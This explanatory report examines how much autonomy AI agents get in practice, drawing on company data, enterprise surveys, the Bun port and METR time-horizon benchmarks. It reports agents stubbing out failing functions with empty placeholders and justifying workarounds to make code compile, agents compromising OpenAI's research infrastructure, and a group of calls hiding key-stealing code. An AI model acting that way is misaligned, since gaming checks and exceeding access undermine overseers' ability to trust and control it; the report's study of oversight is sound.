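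Claude also rated the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A high autonomy score means that the agent seems to be acting independently, and a low one means that it is following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and published the average scores of some of the groups at the extremes:

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
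| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

In the first five rows, agents have less freedom where a mistake would do more harm, as one would hope. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, though Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups are evaluations. A handful of groups chosen for their extreme scores can't establish a general pattern anyway. The researchers recommend using the scores only to compare actions with each other. Even then, it seems odd that trading cryptocurrency has a lower risk score than fixing a bug.

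Anthropic sells the model behind these agents and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The API data show that people are less involved in complex work, but not whether the work goes wrong more often as a result, which a regulator would need to know.

### Companies that let changes go live without approval

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat about whether companies require a person to approve an agent's work before it goes live. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents said they already let some changes go into production based on automated tests alone, or were working to allow it within a year. In August, the share was 56%.

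There were 140 respondents in August. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Answer in August 2026 | Respondents (of 140) | Share of the 118 that deploy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for certain low-risk agents or changes | 38 | 32% |
| Working to allow it within 12 months | 28 | 24% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 49 | 42% |
| Unsure | 3 | 3% |
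| Do not deploy autonomous agents | 22 | Not included |

Fewer than a third of the companies with agents had removed human approval, and only for low-risk cases. The 56% also includes companies that planned to remove it but had not yet done so. The combined figure could therefore fall just because companies changed their plans, even if every agent still ran the same way.

The July survey covered 108 companies, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the customer-experience firm Renascence. If about 90 of them deployed agents, the same proportion as in August, and both groups were random samples, the 95% range for the fall would be about 6 to 32 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

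But both groups consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so neither was a random sample. Plumb describes "a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations", but she also notes that the two groups were separate, so the surveys can't show that any company changed its mind.

Plumb considers one difference between the groups, the share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because those people were more willing than the others to do without human approval in both months. Among them, willingness fell from 88% to 61%. With July's mix of respondents, the August total would have been about 55% instead of 56%, assuming that both kinds of respondent were equally likely to deploy agents.

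A difference in who answered the two surveys could matter more. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August survey probably reached more OpenAI customers. If so, the two groups may also have differed in their attitude to human approval.

The June figure makes a steady trend look even less likely. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, an account of VentureBeat's June survey of 157 companies, puts the share at 66% and describes the results as "directional, not precise". The share would then have risen by nine points in a month and fallen by 19 in the next. The June figure may also include companies without autonomous agents. If so, the comparable figure for August is 47% (66 of 140), which is also 19 points below June's.

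Renascence concluded from the July data that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in use were moving faster towards removing people from deployment decisions. A month later, the survey suggested the opposite. Because the groups are so small and changeable, it would take several more months of data to tell whether policies had changed or only the respondents had.

It is also not quite clear whether the respondents were thinking of changes made by agents or changes made to them. Plumb writes of agents that deploy code or system changes. Machine Learning Times, which reprinted VentureBeat's account of an earlier survey, uses the phrase "deploying agent changes to production", which could also mean releasing a new version of the agent. A company might treat the two differently, for example by letting a coding agent fix a typo on a website without approval but requiring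 a person to approve every new version of the agent, or the reverse.

Companies have a good reason to keep people involved. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed in the previous year. Plumb doesn't name this as the cause of the fall, since the survey didn't establish one. Human review was the area where respondents most often expected the largest growth in investment, but the share choosing it barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August.

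### Surveys from companies that sell agent services

Other business surveys differ widely on how much freedom companies give agents, and most of their publishers or sponsors sell related products or services. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes autonomously (Lichtenberg, 2025). A year later, Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reported that 59.5% of large companies had agents running autonomously in production.

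| Source | Who answered | Finding | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | 603 leaders worldwide, July 2025 | 6% fully trust agents with core processes | The sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, sell automation and cloud services |
| Caylent | 200 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 staff in the US and Canada | 59.5% run agents autonomously in production | Sells cloud services as a partner of Amazon and Anthropic |

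Both results can be true. A company that lets one agent sort support tickets without approval has an agent running autonomously in production, but it may not trust any agent to run its payroll. All respondents to the Caylent survey were already working with agents or exploring their use, so the survey is weak evidence about companies that have stayed away from agents.

The 98% in Caylent's headline is less informative. It is the share of leaders who could name conditions under which they would let agents make changes in production on their own. Those conditions could be so strict that no current agent meets them, so the 98% could include leaders who plan to keep requiring human approval for years.

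The measure closest to Anthropic's comes from a survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. In that survey, people verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. This does little to support Anthropic's 73%, because Claude labelled individual tool calls from their context, whereas survey respondents had to estimate what happens across their organisation. The units may also differ, since a "decision" could be a single tool call or the outcome of a hundred.

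The 69% is also hard to reconcile with APMdigest's report that only 47% of organisations in the same survey validate agent outputs through human review. Respondents may also have counted a decision as verified when someone looked at a data-quality check or a monitoring alert, or the organisations with human review may rely on agents much more heavily than the others.

The survey's breakdown by organisation is easier to interpret. According to APMdigest, 64% use a mix of autonomous and supervised agents, 23% use only supervised ones, and 13% use only fully autonomous ones. So 87% of these organisations supervise at least some of their agents, but one in the mixed group could supervise nine of its ten agents or only one.

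The respondents must also have used "fully autonomous" fairly loosely, because *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of criteria for describing agents, states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. They probably meant agents that finish their usual tasks without approval, even if people still choose those tasks, set the permissions and can switch the agent off.

Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed more than 500 US business and technology leaders, and 61% expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Only 5% of the organisations said their business processes were highly prepared for agents. Deloitte advises companies on the transition to autonomous agents, so it benefits when they expect this transition.

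## Agents that work for hours: OpenAI, Anthropic and the Bun port

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents far more heavily than most of their customers do. At both companies, agents now run for several hours for every hour an employee works. In May 2026, one engineer at Anthropic supervised dozens of agents as they translated a half-million-line program in 11 days. But people still had to step in during most of the longer tasks OpenAI's agents completed. Total running time is also a poor guide to how long any one agent works alone, and almost all the figures come from the two companies, which sell the agents.

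### OpenAI's research staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how the company's researchers use coding agents, puts total agent running time in mid-August at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. A workday here is eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is almost 25 hours. A researcher could reach about that total with one agent running day and night, or with 50 agents running for half an hour each. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

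Individual use also differs widely from the average. The median researcher uses over $600 worth of model time a day at API prices, and one in ten uses over $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. If running time is as uneven as spending, the typical researcher has far less than 3.1 workdays of agent activity to supervise.

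OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at individual tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

That result means that even if agents had succeeded at every task in the group, they would have completed fewer than half without a person stepping in. If, to use invented figures, they succeeded at 70% of tasks and people intervened in 55% of those successes, agents succeeded unaided at only about 32% of tasks. The task length at which agents succeeded unaided 80% of the time must therefore have been shorter than four to eight hours, unless they did better on longer tasks.

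The agents might have done better than that if left entirely alone. Some interventions probably had nothing to do with mistakes, as in Claude Code, and a single short remark counts the same as ten corrections. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may well include the most open-ended research, where an agent is likely to need more help.

OpenAI also announced in the post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies that the system works under human direction, so a system could meet it even if people intervened often.

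OpenAI sorted the text its researchers' agents wrote into types of work. Code made up the largest share in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Counting text understates planning, because a decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while the code for that experiment may take thousands of lines. Counting hours would overstate monitoring, because an agent can watch an experiment all night with almost nothing to do.

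Some evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

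At Anthropic, agents run for even longer in total. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents, which an employee directs, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, not counting autonomous agents. According to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the two kinds together overtook human working time in March. The data are Anthropic's own, although two of the four researchers work elsewhere, at MIT and the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

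The ratio depends on how the researchers counted hours. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, they assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. If employees work 60 hours, the ratio drops to four to one. For agents, the researchers added up the running time of every agent and helper agent, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. A main agent and five helpers that run side by side for ten minutes therefore count as a full hour.

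The study's other widely reported figure is that agents spend about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, BusinessToday and Diario TI all report it this way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead writes that waits for people cause 80% of session *delays*, which would be a much weaker claim. If an agent works for nine hours and loses one to delays, 80% of the delays is only 48 minutes. The stronger version is probably right, since Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also writes that the agents wait for people more than they work.

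An agent can spend 80% of its time waiting even when its turns are short. The median turn in ordinary Claude Code use lasts about 45 seconds, so an agent reaches 80% if the person takes three minutes to read the result and reply. If the 80% figure includes long breaks, sessions that people leave open overnight could account for much of it.

Agents can wait most of the time even if their user never takes a break. Suppose an employee needs one minute to read each result and reply, and spends the whole day going from session to session. All the numbers in this table are invented or follow from that assumption:

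| Open sessions | Agents in each | Length of each turn | Agent hours per employee hour | Session time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 minute | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 minute | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 minute | 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 1 | 6 minutes | 6 | 14% |
| 30 | 1 | 6 minutes | 6 | 80% |

Five sessions of six agents each would produce both of Anthropic's figures even if no agent worked for more than a minute at a time, so neither figure is evidence of long unattended runs. The table also shows why human attention limits output. With six-minute turns, going from seven sessions to 30 adds a lot of waiting but no work. To increase output, the employee has to get more agent work from each minute of attention, through longer turns, more helpers or quicker reviews.

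Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. They may matter little, because a waiting agent generates no text and so costs almost nothing, while an employee waiting for an agent still draws a salary. It can make sense to keep spare sessions open so that people always have something to review.

The amount of reading is a more serious problem. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", such as using some agents to build tools to keep track of the others. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to BusinessToday.

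The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that stays slow limits how much faster the whole job can get. For example, if review used to take a fifth of the time and agents now did the rest ten times as fast, the whole job would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it at most five times as fast.

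Even so, code commits per engineer rose about fivefold and deals per salesperson rose 70% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, according to TechRadar. More commits don't necessarily mean more useful software. Diario TI reports that the researchers also followed the same employees as they adopted agents and found that their output rose, but concede that people with ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt them.

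Still, counts like these are better evidence than employees' own impressions. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude had made them 50% more productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

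### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Claude Code depends on it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he had agents translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In Zig, developers have to make sure by hand that the program frees memory exactly once, and mistakes in this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

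Sumner ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code between May 3 and May 14, 2026, with a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. In a typical workflow, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at API prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original code.

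| Stage | What the agents did | What checked their work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote rules for translating Zig into Rust | Reviewing agents, then Sumner |
| Trial | Translated three files | Two reviewing agents per file |
| Translation | Translated all 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents per file |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | The compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Testing | Fixed whatever made tests fail | Bun's existing tests and two reviewing agents |

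The project ran for 11 days, but each job was small, such as translating one file or fixing one batch of errors. In this way the port resembles the fixed workflows that most of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues use, but Claude wrote the port's workflows on Sumner's instructions and revised them whenever he found a problem.

About two minutes into the full translation, agents began to interfere with one another's unsaved work in the shared copy of the code. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

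In both cases he corrected the workflow instead of the code, so one instruction changed what dozens of agents did next. Such interventions make a count hard to interpret, because an engineer who changes the workflow twice may exert more control than one who makes 50 small corrections.

### Why one engineer could supervise the port

Sumner spent a lot of time supervising the port, but little relative to the amount of code. He writes that he was "closely monitoring" Claude Code and spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output for problems. He couldn't have read all the code, because the port added just over a million lines, or about 3,800 for every hour of those 11 days. Instead, he compared parts of the old and new code himself and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

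Bun's existing tests did much of the checking that Sumner could not. On one version of Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, which the port did not affect, so he could run them on both the old and new versions. In the two days after the first run on the company's automated test system, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. By May 14 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner reports that nobody had deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed that they were running before he merged the new code.

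The job was also unusually well defined, because the new program had to do what the old one did. If an agent was unsure how a function should behave, it could look at the original. An agent that adds a new feature has no original to consult, so a person has to decide what the feature should do and whether the result is good. The compiler also helped by listing 16,000 specific errors that Sumner could divide among the agents.

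Mistakes could also do little damage, because the agents worked on a separate copy of the code, and merging it did not put it straight into an official release. Sumner could have thrown all the work away and lost only time and money. He also knew Bun better than anyone, which must have made it much easier to notice when something looked wrong.

The reviewing agents probably gave less assurance than the same number of independent reviewers would have, because they used the same model as the agents that wrote the code and may have shared its blind spots. Each reviewer saw only the changes, without the reasoning behind them, and was told to find faults. They did catch real bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible.

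At least 19 new bugs got past the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Rust removes checks of that type from the finished program, so the file never reached the list, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working for some projects. The bug didn't appear in the version developers use for testing, which keeps them. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, and that the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

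Outsiders can verify part of this account. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had used the Rust version since June, but it can't confirm his estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. Sumner adds that the team would never have spent that year, so it is more accurate to say that agents made the project possible than that they saved three years of labour.

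Few companies could supervise agents this way today. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set, let alone a million checks. Agents could help write such tests, but an agent that misunderstands what a program should do may write tests that repeat the mistake.

### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

Tests can show that finished code works but miss harmful things that agents do along the way. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some other work resumed under stronger controls while the rest stayed on hold, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its agents'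 activity.

On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions for one model, Astra, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount they used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

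OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers switched to models they could still use. The evidence covers only one week, but if the pattern holds, restrictions on one model may change which models a company trains without slowing its training overall. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist published a separate post around the same time as these figures, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

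## Why field use looks shorter than benchmark results

By early 2026, the best AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, according to the research organisation METR. Yet most of the deployed agents in the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues take at most ten steps before they need user input, and half of all Claude Code turns end within about 45 seconds. Much of this contrast comes from comparing different units and dates. A real gap remains, and the best available evidence suggests that it has more to do with how often agents fail at real work than with users' timidity.

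### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Its methods and results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

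Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. METR staff check suspicious passes for cheating. Most of the 2026 figures come from a version of the test suite with 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

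Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The length at any other success rate is

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a β of 0.6 it is about a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the second case. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, but the figures in METR's (2026) review of its own method, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, put the model's 80% horizon at only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

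A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore find the agent very dependable or useless, depending on which of these tasks its work resembles.

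### The latest values

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Not given here |

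The first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January with results for METR's enlarged suite. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% values of recent models by up to 20%.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are long enough. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours, so METR has almost no data to determine the curve beyond that point. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

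The 12 hours may well be too high. METR's estimates of task length are noisy, so the longest tasks probably include several whose length was overestimated. When METR tried to correct for this, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and doing both lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR considers the noise correction very uncertain. All three figures are within the published interval, but the lowest is less than half the 12 hours that most people quote.

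METR has since changed what it tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. In November, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new time horizon plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Values from the old and new suites shouldn't be plotted on the same line without adjustment, because the previous change of suite alone raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

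### Ten steps, 45 minutes and 16 hours

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | How far an agent can go before it needs user input | A threshold that 68% of 60 deployed systems stay within |
| 45 minutes | Elapsed time, including any waiting | The longest one in 1,000 Claude Code turns |
| 16 hours | Working time a skilled person would need | Software tasks that a model passes half the time |

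Ten steps, 45 minutes and 16 hours could all describe the same run. Suppose an agent gets a programming job that would take a person 16 hours. It writes a large piece of code, starts a four-minute test, reads the errors and tries again, and finishes after ten such cycles. The agent has done 16 hours' worth of human work in ten steps and about 45 minutes. The gap between 45 minutes and 16 hours therefore doesn't show that more than 15 hours of ability go unused.

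This example is extreme, but agents do tend to finish the same job in fewer actions and less time than people. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually, and they need to look up less information.

### The survey and the models of its day

The dates of the field data and benchmark results matter too, because time horizons have grown fast. In METR's January table, they doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards. At that rate, a six-month gap between the two makes the comparison wrong by a factor of about four.

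The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were using models such as o3. GPT-5 came out while their survey was open, so many of the agents surveyed must have predated it. The right benchmark figures to compare with the 68% are therefore 121 minutes for o3 and perhaps 214 minutes for GPT-5. Using Mythos Preview's 16 hours instead makes the gap look four to eight times as wide as it was.

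Even a horizon of two to three and a half hours is too long for a business that needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, quotes METR's 80% horizons from August 2025: 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. These come from the older suite, on which GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A builder who wanted an 80% success rate on work about as hard for a model as METR's tasks would have had to choose jobs that a person could do in under half an hour. An agent may well need no more than ten steps for a job of that size, so the survey and the benchmark hardly contradicted each other in 2025.

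Differences in dates can't explain the low figures from 2026, when much more capable models were in everyday use.

### Do users hold agents back?

Anthropic attributes part of the gap to a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Besides trends in Claude Code, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that the latitude models get "lags behind what they can handle".

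In a footnote, however, Anthropic rightly declines to draw conclusions from comparing the two measures. If Opus 4.5 works seven times as fast as a person, which is consistent with METR's "several times faster", it needs about 42 minutes for a task that takes a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code could therefore already include tasks at the limit of what the model can do. Such turns are rare, but that may only mean that people rarely have such tasks.

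METR's tests also have no users to interrupt the agent and no real consequences if it fails. Someone who won't leave a model alone with a live customer database for five hours may have judged its abilities quite accurately, because an even chance of success is a good reason to supervise it.

A better test is to look at what happens when people do hand over long tasks. In a November 2026 follow-up to its post on research acceleration, OpenAI reports how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

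| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These researchers know the models well and use them heavily, but in March their agents completed fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A month earlier, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do half of all 12-hour tasks. The models and tasks are different, but it seems unlikely that people elsewhere were leaving much of their agents' ability unused at the time by giving them short tasks.

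As with OpenAI's earlier figures, some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, so some of the missing successes could be overhang after all.

An overhang, where agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, is more plausible for particular kinds of work than for all work combined. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. A researcher who supervises all three equally closely is probably too strict about the monitoring and may be too relaxed about the code, and neither mistake would show up in an overall average.

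For the agents in the 2025 survey, "overhang" is a slightly misleading word. Where builders limit their agents on purpose, they leave some ability unused so that they can predict the system's behaviour, and better information about the model would not necessarily change their minds.

### How much reliability costs

Most businesses would not accept an agent that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for estimating what a 50% horizon means at higher success rates. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (measured in human time) as in any other minute. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

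p = 0.5^(t/h), so t = h × log₂(1/p)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at any moment during a task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as it does when success rates are multiplied step by step. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks 50% of the time would then reach 80% success only on tasks of about 5 hours 9 minutes (16 hours × log₂(1/0.8), which is 0.322). For 99% success, the length falls to about 14 minutes (16 hours × log₂(1/0.99), which is 0.0145).

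The next table compares Ord's model with METR's curve for Opus 4.6. The values in the last column below 80% extend that curve to success rates for which METR publishes no horizon.

| Success rate | Ord's model, 16-hour horizon | Ord's model, Opus 4.6 | METR's curve, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
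| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, Ord's model predicts a horizon for Opus 4.6 more than three times as long as METR measured. It also overestimates Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. From a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the model predicts at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but the published estimates are 3 hours 6 minutes and, in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about 4 hours.

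Part of the mismatch comes from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this effect by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. For a 50% horizon of 9 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so a few failures on trivial tasks account for much of the difference.

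The rest probably comes from differences between tasks. Suppose a model can't do 10% of tasks, whatever their length, and fails at a constant rate on the others. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it has to succeed on 89% of the tasks it can do. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 80% horizon is then about 3 hours 12 minutes, close to the lower estimate for Mythos Preview. The 10% is invented, and the impossible tasks in METR's data must be mostly long ones, because failures on easy tasks are rare. But GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others of the same length, so such differences are large.

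METR also tried a more flexible curve, a Weibull survival curve, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as a task goes on:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Ord's model is the special case where k is 1 and the risk of failure is constant. If k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start. After correcting for noise in the task lengths, METR obtained horizons of 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%, which imply a k of about 0.66. At that value, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. This may be because agents fail the impossible tasks early, leaving mostly manageable ones, rather than because they improve as they work.

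How much a step limit helps depends on why the agent fails. If failure were equally likely at every step, a limit would reduce the risk in proportion to the steps it removed. If the agent fails mainly because it can't do certain kinds of task, a limit mostly stops runs that were going well. In that case, a builder would do better to find out which tasks the agent can do and let it finish them.

The estimates in the bottom row of the table are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Still, all the estimates suggest that if a company needs 99 runs in 100 to succeed, with no person to catch the failures, the best model of early 2026 can manage jobs of minutes rather than hours.

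### Short jobs

Many runs may be short because the tasks are small. The median Claude Code turn stayed about the same length for months while models improved rapidly. If ability had been the main constraint on ordinary requests, typical turns would probably have changed too, although faster models and an influx of new users could have hidden the change.

METR defines a long task as one that can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an agent may process insurance claims all night, but each task is only as long as one claim. A company with many such cases doesn't need an agent with a 16-hour time horizon, though it would gain a lot from one that makes fewer mistakes on each case.

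Making such jobs shorter may not help. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose with length on tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. If business tasks follow the same pattern, an agent should be nearly as reliable on a half-hour job as on a five-minute one. A builder who splits the half-hour job into six pieces would then gain little reliability and create six occasions for something to go wrong.

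Fithian also concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company with half-hour jobs could therefore have gained most of the practical benefit in one fairly quick jump, and later growth in the horizon would barely change its usage logs.

### The cost of checking

An agent with an even chance of success can still be worth using if someone can quickly tell whether it succeeded. Suppose a job takes a person an hour. The person first checks the agent's result and, if it is wrong, does the whole job by hand. The expected time is the checking time plus the chance of failure times 60 minutes:

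| Agent's success rate | With a 5-minute check | With a 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 80% | 17 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 41 minutes |

The agent saves time only if checking its work takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the length of the job. With a five-minute check, even the unreliable agent saves 25 minutes. With a 40-minute check, it wastes ten minutes, and a nearly perfect agent saves only 19. The table assumes that the check always finds the error. If the check can miss an error that would do serious damage, a high success rate matters much more.

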